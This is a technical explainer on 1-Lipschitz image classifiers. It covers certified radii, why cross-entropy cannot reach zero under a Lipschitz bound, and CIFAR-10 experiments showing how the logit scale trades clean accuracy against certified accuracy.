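# Underfitting, bounded logits and cross-entropy in 1-Lipschitz networks

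## Lipschitz bounds, class scores and what it means to fit the data

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is designed so that its output cannot change by more than its input does. Researchers study such networks mainly as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. An alteration too small to see can change an ordinary image classifier's answer. Running a 1-Lipschitz classifier once on an image gives a distance within which no alteration can change its answer. Other methods with guarantees require more computation. Exact verification requires solving an NP-hard problem. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, can need up to 100,000 runs for one image, according to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2023).

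1-Lipschitz classifiers have this guarantee, but they usually label fewer images correctly than ordinary classifiers do. Researchers disagree about why. One common explanation is underfitting, meaning poor performance on the training data. Whether that explanation holds depends on what counts as fitting the data.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

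‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Distances here are Euclidean, so the distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences over all their pixel values. A 1-Lipschitz network has L of at most 1, while an unconstrained network has no limit on L during training.

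A classifier outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true class, and it falls towards zero as p approaches 1. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is negative when the prediction is wrong.

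Given a picture of a cat, a three-class network might output logits of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for horse. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.388, 0.351 and 0.260. The prediction is correct with a margin of 0.1, but the cross-entropy is 0.946, not far below the 1.099 (ln 3) for equal probabilities.

Training code often multiplies the logits by a constant s, the logit scale, before the softmax. This is the same as dividing them by a temperature T = 1/s. With s = 20, the cat picture's logits become 10, 8 and 2, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.881 and the cross-entropy drops to 0.127. The order of the classes stays the same. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses τ for the multiplier, while *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the divisor, so a large τ has opposite effects in the two papers.

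### The certified radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that, for a network with Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation shorter than margin / (√2·L) can change a correct prediction. This distance is called the certified radius.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a perturbation of length r moves the logits by a vector d. By the definition of L, the length of d is at most L·r. The gap between the true class y and some other class j then changes by d_y − d_j. For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), so

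|d_y − d_j| ≤ √2 · √(d_y² + d_j²) ≤ √2 · ‖d‖ ≤ √2 · L · r.

Every such gap starts at or above the margin, so they all stay positive as long as √2·L·r is smaller than the margin, which proves the claim.

The factor √2 comes from the worst case, in which the true class's logit falls by exactly as much as the runner-up's rises. For the cat picture, the smallest logit change that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 0.05 and raises "dog" by 0.05. The logits then move a distance of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071, so if L is 1, the image must move at least that far. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for other Lp norms, with a factor of 2^((p−1)/p).

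Rescaling the logits does not change the certified radius. If we count the scale of 20 as part of the network, the cat picture's margin becomes 2 and the Lipschitz constant becomes 20, so their ratio stays the same. Chiron and colleagues conclude that adjusting the temperature after training can correct a network's confidence but cannot make the network more robust.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness when the network's Lipschitz constant L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers around one photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56, a standard image network, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

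A certified radius is a lower bound, so the nearest image that changes the prediction may lie much further away. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within that radius, even if the prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore set the certified radius of a misclassified example to zero and report certified accuracy, the share of examples that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no perturbation.

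The most common radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. This allows only a small change to a 32×32 colour image, such as shifting one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a step each. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. The best network in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) had a clean accuracy of 87.0% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark of 32×32 colour images. Its certified accuracy was 78.1% at 36/255 and 53.5% at 108/255.

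### How the networks are built

Computing L exactly for an ordinary network after training is NP-hard, and the easily computed upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, can be very loose. For a small convolutional network with no special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound was about 40 times the true constant, which makes the certified radius about 40 times too small.

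Designers instead stack layers that each have a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, its largest singular value. Many designs make the matrix orthogonal, which sets every singular value to 1 and preserves lengths exactly. Smaller singular values would shrink the gradients during training, and after many layers the network would be much flatter than the bound permits. Activation functions can cause the same problem. ReLU, the usual choice, is 1-Lipschitz, but it replaces negative numbers with zero, which blocks the gradient wherever the input is negative. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proposed GroupSort, which divides the numbers into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient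 keeps its length. Most 1-Lipschitz networks now use MaxMin, the version of GroupSort that sorts pairs.

### Three ways to fit a training set

A network fits its training set by loss if the average cross-entropy is close to zero. It fits by labels if it classifies every training example correctly, so that every margin is positive. It fits with a required margin if every margin reaches a chosen size, normally √2·L·ε, which guarantees 100% certified accuracy on the training set at the target radius ε. For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the required margin is about 0.2.

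The cat picture shows how much these can differ. Each row of the table gives the logits shared by every example in a hypothetical training set, with the true class first. The network has L = 1, and the scale s is part of the loss.

| Logits | Scale s | Cross-entropy | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 0.946 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
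| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.3 | 0.212 |

With the logits and scale of the top row, the network fits the labels with 100% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 is zero and its loss is nearly as high as that of uniform guessing. Raising the scale to 20 cuts the loss to about an eighth without changing the network, its predictions or its certified radii. With the logits of the bottom row, every example meets the required margin, but the loss is still 0.880.

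If every example meets a required positive margin, the network labels them all correctly. The same is true if the cross-entropy is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on every example, because the true class then has more than half the probability. At a fixed scale, a low loss requires a large margin. With s = 1, reaching a cross-entropy of 0.127 would take a margin of about 2, and so a certified radius of about 1.4, ten times the usual benchmark. A 1-Lipschitz network's scores can vary only by a limited amount over a bounded set of images, so its cross-entropy at a fixed scale cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. A high training loss is therefore weak evidence that such a network cannot learn the labels.

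### Capacity, loss or data

The oldest explanation for the lower accuracy is that 1-Lipschitz networks lack capacity, the ability to represent the functions that the task needs, and this has been proved for some designs. Anil and colleagues showed that a network with ReLU activations and weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent even the absolute value function. They also proved that GroupSort networks, which use sorting activations, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, given suitable limits on the weights. Brau and colleagues point to a similar result for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and note that the case of several outputs remains open.

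The capacity argument today is mostly about networks of practical size. Hu, Leino and colleagues wrote that the leading methods are more prone to underfitting than overfitting, and that even networks with many parameters may underfit. They suspect that a little slack in each layer's bound multiplies with depth and restricts deep networks more than necessary. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes underfitting even on CIFAR-100, a small dataset with 100 classes. It also reports that the paper's own design kept improving as it grew to between one and two billion parameters.

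Béthune and colleagues blame the loss, and hold the default scale of s = 1 partly responsible for the poor accuracy in earlier work. They argue that the constraint rules out no decision boundary, because any unconstrained network g has some finite Lipschitz constant L, and g/L is a 1-Lipschitz function that gives every input the same label as g. The argument is sound, but it concerns only labels. Dividing by L also shrinks every margin, so the certified radius stays as small as it was. In the ResNet-56 example, the prediction changes at a distance of about 0.07, so no rescaled copy of that network could have a certified radius larger than that there. The existence of a good 1-Lipschitz function also doesn't mean that training will find it.

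These two explanations are not always clearly distinct. Chiron and colleagues write that fixing L at 1 often hinders expressivity and keeps networks from producing large margins, which seems to describe a lack of capacity. But the remedy they describe is a loss with a temperature and an offset subtracted from the true class's logit during training.

A third group of results suggests that the amount of training data limits performance. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set with a required margin but did much worse on test images. They concluded that capacity is "not the current bottleneck" and that more training data would help most. They had taken a different view in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), where they wrote that fitting the training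 data generally seemed a bigger challenge than generalising from it.

Prach and Lampert later conclude only that their networks have enough capacity for the amount of data now available, and they expect larger models to help once there is far more. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while *LipNeXt* trains its billion-parameter networks on ImageNet, which has more than a million, so both findings can be true.

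## Why cross-entropy cannot reach zero under a Lipschitz bound

Béthune and colleagues rescale a network by dividing it by its Lipschitz constant L. This leaves every predicted label unchanged but shrinks the gaps between the scores, and cross-entropy depends on those gaps.

### What the bound restricts

A Lipschitz bound restricts the slope of the scores, but not the shape of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Béthune and colleagues prove this for two classes, using a classifier that predicts the class from the sign of a single score f(x). For a given boundary, f(x) is the signed distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by some distance changes f by at most that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. If the two classes lie any positive distance apart, a function of this kind labels every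 example correctly.

To illustrate the point, they trained a small 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, on a grid of 400 × 400 points. It learned the distances with a mean absolute error below 1. The problem was two-dimensional and the network learned from the distances themselves, so the experiment is evidence about what such a network can represent, but not about what it would learn from labelled photographs.

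The rescaling argument requires a finite L, and some networks have none. Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. A constant still exists over a bounded set of inputs, but it may be enormous. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the attention layers and trained language models of 145 million parameters with a known bound on L, measured in a rescaled Euclidean norm. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. A constrained model matched the baseline only when its bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

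In theory, dividing that model's logits by 10²⁶⁴ would give a 1-Lipschitz model with the same accuracy, but in 32-bit arithmetic every logit would round to zero. The bound is probably very loose, since Newhouse and colleagues found a maximum activation of 160 in this model on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Still, a rescaled copy can exist in theory and be of little help to someone who has to train one.

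The bound also does not restrict the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant to one class's logit on every input does not change the differences between inputs, so biases do not affect L. A 1-Lipschitz network could give "cat" a logit 1,000 higher than the others on every image and reach a loss of practically zero on a training set that contains only cats. If the set also contains dogs, the same bias produces a loss of about 1,000 on each dog image. The limit on the loss therefore comes from examples with different labels.

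### The lowest loss for two examples

Take one positive example x₊ and one negative example x₋ at distance d, and a 1-Lipschitz network with a single score f. With y = +1 or −1 for the label, the binary cross-entropy at logit scale s is

log(1 + exp(−s·y·f(x))).

Write a = f(x₊) and b = −f(x₋), so that a low loss needs both a and b to be large. The Lipschitz bound limits their sum:

a + b = f(x₊) − f(x₋) ≤ d.

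As a function of t, the loss φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−s·t)) is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. The average of φ(a) and φ(b) is therefore at least the value of φ at the average of a and b. Since φ also decreases, and the average of a and b is at most d/2,

mean loss = ½[φ(a) + φ(b)] ≥ φ((a + b)/2) ≥ log(1 + exp(−s·d/2)).

A bias can raise a by lowering b, but by convexity an unequal split gives a higher loss than an equal one. The network reaches the limit exactly when f rises with slope 1 along the straight line from x₋ to x₊ and crosses zero halfway. It then labels both examples correctly, each with a certified radius of d/2. (With a single score, the certified radius is |f(x)|/L, without the factor √2.) No classifier could give both examples a larger radius, since the two balls would overlap. So a network can have a substantial loss even when its predictions on these examples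 are as accurate and robust as possible.

The same reasoning covers a whole training set with equally many positive and negative examples. Pair each positive with a negative, apply the limit to every pair and take the average. By convexity again, the mean loss is at least

log(1 + exp(−s·d̄/2)),

where d̄ is the average distance within the pairs. Every pairing gives a valid limit, and the one with the shortest average distance gives the highest. That shortest average is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two classes.

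### The lowest loss for several classes

Now take one example from each of K classes, with no two of them further than D apart. The network has K logits, and fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. Let mᵢⱼ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xᵢ) be the lead that the true class i has over class j on example xᵢ. The cross-entropy on that example is

log(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−s·mᵢⱼ)).

For any two examples, the leads add up to

mᵢⱼ + mⱼᵢ = [fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(xⱼ)] − [fⱼ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ)].

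This is the difference between two coordinates of the vector f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ). The length of that vector is at most D, and two of its coordinates can differ by at most √2 times its length, as in the proof of the certified radius. The two leads therefore add up to at most √2·D, and the average lead over all pairs is at most D/√2. The cross-entropy is convex in the leads and treats all the wrong classes alike, so for a given average it is lowest when all the leads are equal. This gives

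mean loss ≥ log(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−s·D/√2)).

If every pair of the K examples is exactly D apart, some 1-Lipschitz function reaches this value. For K = 2, the exponent is s·D/√2. This is larger than the s·d/2 found above because the difference between two logits can change √2 times as fast as a single score.

With ten classes and D = 1, the limit takes these values. For comparison, uniform guessing has a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

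| Logit scale s | Lowest possible mean cross-entropy | Probability of the true class at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.031 | 97% |
| 64 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | almost 100% |

One network can achieve every row of the table, because only the scale s in the loss differs between rows. The network classifies all ten examples correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.5, but at s = 1 its loss looks like that of a network that has learned rather little. The limit is positive at every finite s, although at s = 64 most training code would report a loss of exactly zero, because standard floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 + 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 1.

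How much the limit matters for real images depends on how far apart they are. Two 32×32 colour images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be up to √3,072 ≈ 55.4 apart. If ten examples could all lie that far from one another, the limit at s = 1 would be below 10⁻¹⁶, so the image space is large enough to allow a limit near zero. Differently labelled images that lie close together raise the limit. The loss that a network reaches in practice may be well above this lower limit, because one function has to satisfy the constraints between all the images at once and a trained network is often flatter than its bound allows.

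Networks with similar accuracy can differ in confidence. Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of the images correctly. On unaltered images, the network with the tighter bound gave the correct class a lower average probability, but that probability fell more slowly as adversarial perturbations grew. The networks also differed in optimiser and weight constraint, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz bound.

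Bounded logits also prevent cross-entropy from approaching zero in classifiers without a Lipschitz bound. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that scale each image's feature vector and each class's weight vector to length 1, then multiply their inner product by a factor γ. The resulting logits lie between −γ and γ, so cross-entropy has a positive minimum. In the best arrangement, the class vectors are all equally far apart, and the minimum for ten balanced classes is about 1.38 at γ = 1. This minimum does not depend on the distances between images, because nothing restricts how steeply the features change from one image to the next.

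### Pixel ranges and other changes of unit

The derivations above assume L = 1. For a general L, the scores can differ L times as much, so s·L replaces s in both limits. Doubling the Lipschitz constant therefore has the same effect on the attainable loss as doubling the logit scale. Chiron and colleagues use this equivalence when looking for a value of L at which a trained network needs no temperature correction.

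The scale of the inputs matters in the same way. Converting pixel values from [0, 1] to [0, 255] multiplies every distance by 255, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the new units can change its scores 255 times as much between the same two pictures. Training it with s = 1 is equivalent to training on the original range with s = 255. For the ten examples in the table, the limit would fall from 1.69 to practically zero with the same loss function. Certified radii are also rescaled, so 36/255 becomes 36. Béthune and colleagues likewise describe changing the Lipschitz constant as a change in the units of distance.

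Published values of s are therefore comparable only when the input range is the same. Béthune and colleagues list a range of [0, 1] for some CIFAR-10 experiments and [0, 256] for others, so a scale of 1 with the wider range corresponds to a scale of 256 with the narrower one. Preprocessing can also change the effective scale unintentionally. For example, dividing all pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies it by 4.

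### Why unconstrained training has no minimum

Under a Lipschitz bound, the lowest possible loss is positive and some function attains it. Béthune and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2 for binary cross-entropy on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof starts with a sequence of 1-Lipschitz functions whose losses approach the lowest possible value. The scores in this sequence must stay bounded, because a very large score at one point would force large scores of the same sign over the whole set, making the loss on one of the classes very large. Since the functions are bounded and 1-Lipschitz, a subsequence converges uniformly by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. Its limit is also 1-Lipschitz and has the lowest loss. The theorem considers all 1-Lipschitz functions, so a network of a particular size may not be able to represent the best one.

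Without a bound on the Lipschitz constant L, training may have no network to converge to. Their Proposition 5 considers a sequence of networks whose mean cross-entropy tends to zero on a training set with at least two different labels. The loss on each example must then tend to zero, so the scores of positive examples tend to +∞ and those of negative examples to −∞, and the predicted probabilities approach 1 and 0 respectively. The distance between a positive and a negative example is fixed, so L must tend to infinity as the difference in their scores grows. In a network of fixed depth, the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on L, so the largest weight norm must also grow without limit.

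The smallest example has two inputs, −1 and 1, with labels −1 and +1, and the model f(x) = Wx + b. With b = 0, any positive W classifies both inputs correctly, and at s = 1 the loss is log(1 + exp(−W)). If W can be at most 1, the lowest loss is 0.313, which equals the two-example limit for d = 2. If W is unrestricted, a loss of 0.00005 requires W ≈ 10. Increasing W always lowers the loss, so no finite W minimizes it.

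*Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) proves that the same mechanism operates in ordinary softmax classifiers. If the weight vectors and feature directions are fixed, lengthening the feature vectors of correctly classified examples always lowers the loss. A network that already labels everything correctly can therefore keep reducing its cross-entropy just by enlarging its outputs.

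The divergence is slow, however. Turning the two-example limit around shows that a mean loss of ℓ requires

s·L ≥ (2/d)·log(1/(exp(ℓ) − 1)).

For d = 1, a loss of 0.01 requires s·L of at least 9.2, and a loss of 0.0001 requires 18.4. Each tenfold reduction in the loss adds only about 4.6 to the required s·L. An experiment in *Fix your classifier* (2018) fits this logarithmic pattern. With a normalised final layer, training had trouble converging because the network could not rescale the inputs to the softmax. Adding a single learned multiplier solved the problem, and the multiplier grew roughly logarithmically during training. A learned s would have a similar effect on a 1-Lipschitz network. Once the network classified every example correctly, raising s would reduce the loss indefinitely.

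Béthune and colleagues looked for the divergence in a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy was above 98% after one pass through the data and stayed around 99% afterwards. Over 25 passes, the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices grew about fivefold and had not begun to level off. It grew more with the Adam optimiser than with plain stochastic gradient descent. We would expect this growth from the theorem, but 25 passes cannot establish that it continues forever, and the norm of one layer is not the Lipschitz constant of the network. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, would also prevent the divergence, but the loss would then stay above zero.

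Comparing losses gives a little more evidence. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error has a finite target, with an output of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports lower Lipschitz bounds after training with squared error than with cross-entropy on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional variant of MNIST. The difference was small, and the results were averaged over four runs of a network with one hidden layer.

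### Which examples dominate the gradient

The scale s also determines which examples have the most influence on training. Let m = y·f(x) be the score in favour of the true label, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. The derivative of the binary cross-entropy with respect to m is

−s / (1 + exp(s·m)).

Its size is the weight with which an example pulls on the network. The table gives this weight divided by s for three examples.

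| Logit scale s | Misclassified, m = −0.5 | Barely correct, m = 0.1 | Clearly correct, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |

At s = 0.1 the three examples have almost equal weight. Training then puts nearly as much weight on raising the scores of correct examples as on fixing mistakes, and it will leave an example misclassified if that lets many other scores rise. At s = 8 the misclassified example has about 3,000 times the weight of the clearly correct one. At s = 64 even the barely correct example has almost no influence. A large s therefore favours accuracy, but it leaves little gradient to widen a margin beyond a few multiples of 1/s. The pattern is the same with several classes, where the weight is s·(1 − p) and p is the probability of the true class.

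The undivided weight is also proportional to s when an example is misclassified by a wide margin, so changing s changes the size of the training steps. Béthune and colleagues halved the learning rate whenever they doubled the scale. For a Lipschitz-constrained object detector, *LipSSD* (2026) instead divides the classification loss, cross-entropy on s·f(x), by s. A larger s again improves accuracy but reduces robustness.

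Béthune and colleagues prove that, at the minimum of the loss, a bounded network still receives a nonzero gradient from every training example, because bounded scores keep every probability strictly between 0 and 1. These gradients cancel out on average, so Béthune and colleagues expect training to oscillate near the minimum. The guarantee becomes very weak at large s. In the example with inputs −1 and 1, the weight of each example at W = 1 is 0.27 for s = 1 but about 10⁻²⁶ for s = 64, which is effectively zero.

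The best function at a large s may therefore be quite different from the one that training finds. When every example can be classified correctly, the example with the smallest margin dominates the mean loss at large s. An exact minimiser would make the smallest margin as large as possible, which is good for robustness, but the gradients fade long before training reaches that solution. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect with normalised features. In their setting, the loss is lowest when classes are tightly grouped and well separated. At γ = 64, all their ResNet and vision transformer models reached 100% training accuracy, yet their features remained comparatively far from this arrangement. According to their analysis, the rate of convergence can fall exponentially as γ increases. At γ = 0.1, the features were better than at γ = 64, but the models classified very poorly.

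Unconstrained networks are also sensitive to the scale s, even though they can enlarge their logits to compensate. In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) varied s in image and text models and found that performance on new data depended strongly on it. They attribute this to changes in the course of training rather than in the models' confidence. In a 1-Lipschitz network, s affects training in the same way and also changes which function minimizes the loss.

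### The limit of small scales

As s approaches zero, the preference for an equal pull from every example becomes exact. For small s the binary cross-entropy is approximately

log 2 − s·m/2,

with an error proportional to s²m². Minimising it then amounts to maximising the average of m = y·f(x). If half of the examples are positive and half negative, this average is half the difference between the mean score of the positive class P and that of the negative class Q. By a theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the largest difference that a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(P, Q). This is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the examples of one class to turn it into the other. The lowest possible loss is therefore about

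log 2 − (s/4)·W₁(P, Q).

The pairing argument for two classes gives the same value to first order in s, so that limit is tight when s is small. A Wasserstein GAN, a type of image generator, uses the same optimal function to tell real images from generated ones.

Béthune and colleagues call the average of y·f(x) the mean certifiable robustness. Each correctly classified example adds its certified radius to the average, and each misclassified one subtracts |f(x)|. By this measure, the small-s limit gives the most robust classifier possible. They also show that at larger scales, with a suitable bias, each gradient step on cross-entropy is a step towards the same Wasserstein objective for a reweighted dataset, where each example is weighted by the probability the network gives to the wrong class. At small s those probabilities are all close to one half, so the examples are weighted almost equally.

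The formula with s/4 requires balanced classes. If 60% of the examples are positive, a small-s network does best when its bias makes the average predicted probability 60%. This takes a score of about 0.405/s, or roughly 40 at s = 0.01. If no two examples are more than 10 apart, the scores vary by at most 10, so the network labels every example positive.

Even with balanced classes, the Wasserstein optimum can be a very poor classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 3 with points on a line. In one such arrangement, 20 negative examples lie at 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 76, and 20 positive examples lie at 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 79. The shortest way to move the negatives onto the positives is to shift each one 3 units to the right, so the Wasserstein distance is 3. To reach this value, f must rise by the full 3 units between each negative and the positive to its right.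 The next negative is only 1 unit further on, so f can fall by at most 1 before it has to rise again.

The scores therefore rise from left to right. If f falls by as much as it can in every gap, the negatives get scores of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 38, and the positives get 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 41. The best single threshold classifies only 22 of the 40 examples correctly, or 55%. Béthune and colleagues give 52.5% for this case, which is one example too few, but their conclusion still holds. With n examples in each class, the best threshold classifies n + 2 of the 2n examples correctly, so the accuracy approaches 50% as n grows.

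A 1-Lipschitz classifier can label all 40 examples in the same data correctly, each with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Its output is the signed distance to boundaries placed halfway along every gap. Its average score in favour of the true label is only 0.55, compared with 1.5 for the Wasserstein optimum. The Wasserstein optimum misclassifies some examples, but its very high scores on others more than make up for the loss.

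With its threshold at the average score, the Wasserstein optimum is inaccurate, and it has a lower cross-entropy than the signed distance only when s is below about 0.03. At the default scale, s = 1, its loss is 4.3, compared with 0.46 for the signed distance. The default is therefore far from the Wasserstein limit on this dataset, but if the same points were 100 times closer together, s = 1 would be small enough for the Wasserstein optimum to have the lower loss.

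## Experiments that vary the logit scale

In the last example, with 40 points on a line, the logit scale s determined whether the function with the lowest loss was a good classifier. Nobody can compute that function for photographs, so researchers train the same network at several scales and compare the results. Béthune and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with six scales and six training-set sizes.

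### Six scales on the full training set

The convolutional network had 1.6 million parameters and took pixel values between 0 and 1 as inputs. Each run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, and used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001. Béthune and colleagues left out data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the images, because it would have made it harder to compare training-set sizes.

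The table gives validation results, in per cent, after training on all 50,000 images. The last column is the accuracy under projected gradient descent, an attack that alters an image in small steps to make the network misclassify it.

| Logit scale s | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Under attack at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
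| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

Lowering s from 8 to 2 reduces clean accuracy by 6 points and raises certified accuracy at 36/255 by 14 points. Lowering s further reduces both. At s = 0.25, clean accuracy is 16 points lower than at s = 2, and certified accuracy at that radius is 8 points lower.

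Certified accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct predictions with a large enough radius. That share rises as s falls, from 49% at s = 8 to 78% at s = 2 and 91% at s = 0.25, but by s = 0.25 too few predictions are correct and certified accuracy is below its peak. At larger radii, certified accuracy peaks at a smaller scale, s = 1 for 72/255 and s = 0.5 for 108/255.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain. Béthune and colleagues give one result per setting, and with 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point. The 1.3-point difference between s = 2 and s = 1 could be partly noise, but the drop to 37.0% at s = 0.25 is much too large to be noise.

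The last column suggests that part of the drop in certified accuracy at high scales does not reflect a loss of actual robustness. At s = 8, the certificates at 108/255 cover 2.0% of the images, yet the attack leaves 38.8% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy lies between those figures, because an attack may miss a perturbation that works. At s = 0.25 the two figures are much closer, 29.7% and 35.1%. Accuracy under attack at this radius is highest at s = 2, and it is higher at s = 4 than at s = 1.

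One likely reason is that the gradient fades early at a large s, so little pushes the network to use the full slope its bound allows, and the certificates are loose. The formula for the certified radius may also contribute. In an appendix, Béthune and colleagues derive a radius of margin/2 for multiclass problems, which is smaller than the valid margin/√2. If their table uses that radius, its certified accuracies are all somewhat too low, especially at high scales, where many images have small margins.

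### Smaller training sets

Béthune and colleagues repeated the six runs on random subsets of the training images. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent.

| s | 50,000 images | 25,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 / 30.8 | 59.6 / 28.6 | 55.5 / 28.0 | 49.1 / 26.2 | 44.5 / 26.6 | 37.8 / 25.4 |
| 4 | 62.1 / 42.9 | 58.8 / 39.7 | 57.0 / 38.4 | 50.5 / 34.0 | 45.1 / 30.5 | 37.6 / 27.4 |
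| 2 | 56.8 / 44.6 | 55.7 / 43.9 | 54.0 / 41.6 | 50.3 / 38.6 | 45.6 / 34.4 | 38.6 / 29.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 / 43.3 | 50.1 / 42.4 | 50.1 / 42.1 | 47.8 / 39.8 | 43.9 / 35.8 | 38.5 / 31.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 / 39.8 | 44.9 / 40.0 | 44.5 / 39.2 | 43.9 / 38.2 | 41.8 / 36.3 | 36.3 / 30.9 |
| 0.25 | 40.6 / 37.0 | 39.3 / 35.7 | 39.4 / 35.9 | 38.7 / 35.2 | 37.4 / 33.8 | 33.8 / 30.2 |

At s = 8, cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 lowers clean accuracy by 25 points. At s = 0.25, the same cut lowers it by only 7 points, but increasing the training set from 12,500 images to 50,000 also raises it by only about one point.

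The best scale also falls as the training set shrinks. For clean accuracy, the best scale is 8 with at least 25,000 images, 4 with 12,500 or 5,000, and 2 with fewer than 5,000. For certified accuracy, it is 2 on the two largest sets and 1 or 0.5 on the others. Several of the accuracy differences between scales are smaller than one percentage point.

Béthune and colleagues also plotted training accuracy. At small scales, training and validation accuracy stayed close together and levelled off early, which they describe as underfitting. By this they mean low clean accuracy on the training set, which is a more serious failure than the high loss that the Lipschitz bound makes unavoidable. At larger scales the generalisation gap was wider, and closing it required more data. An unconstrained network overfitted severely. Béthune and colleagues expect the validation accuracy of a 1-Lipschitz network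 to approach that of the unconstrained network as s grows.

The comparison between training-set sizes is weakened because smaller sets also got fewer training steps. Each step used a batch of 1,000 images, so 300 epochs took 15,000 steps on the full set but only 300 on the smallest. Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would typically move a weight by at most about 0.003. Some of the accuracy lost on small subsets may therefore come from stopping training too early.

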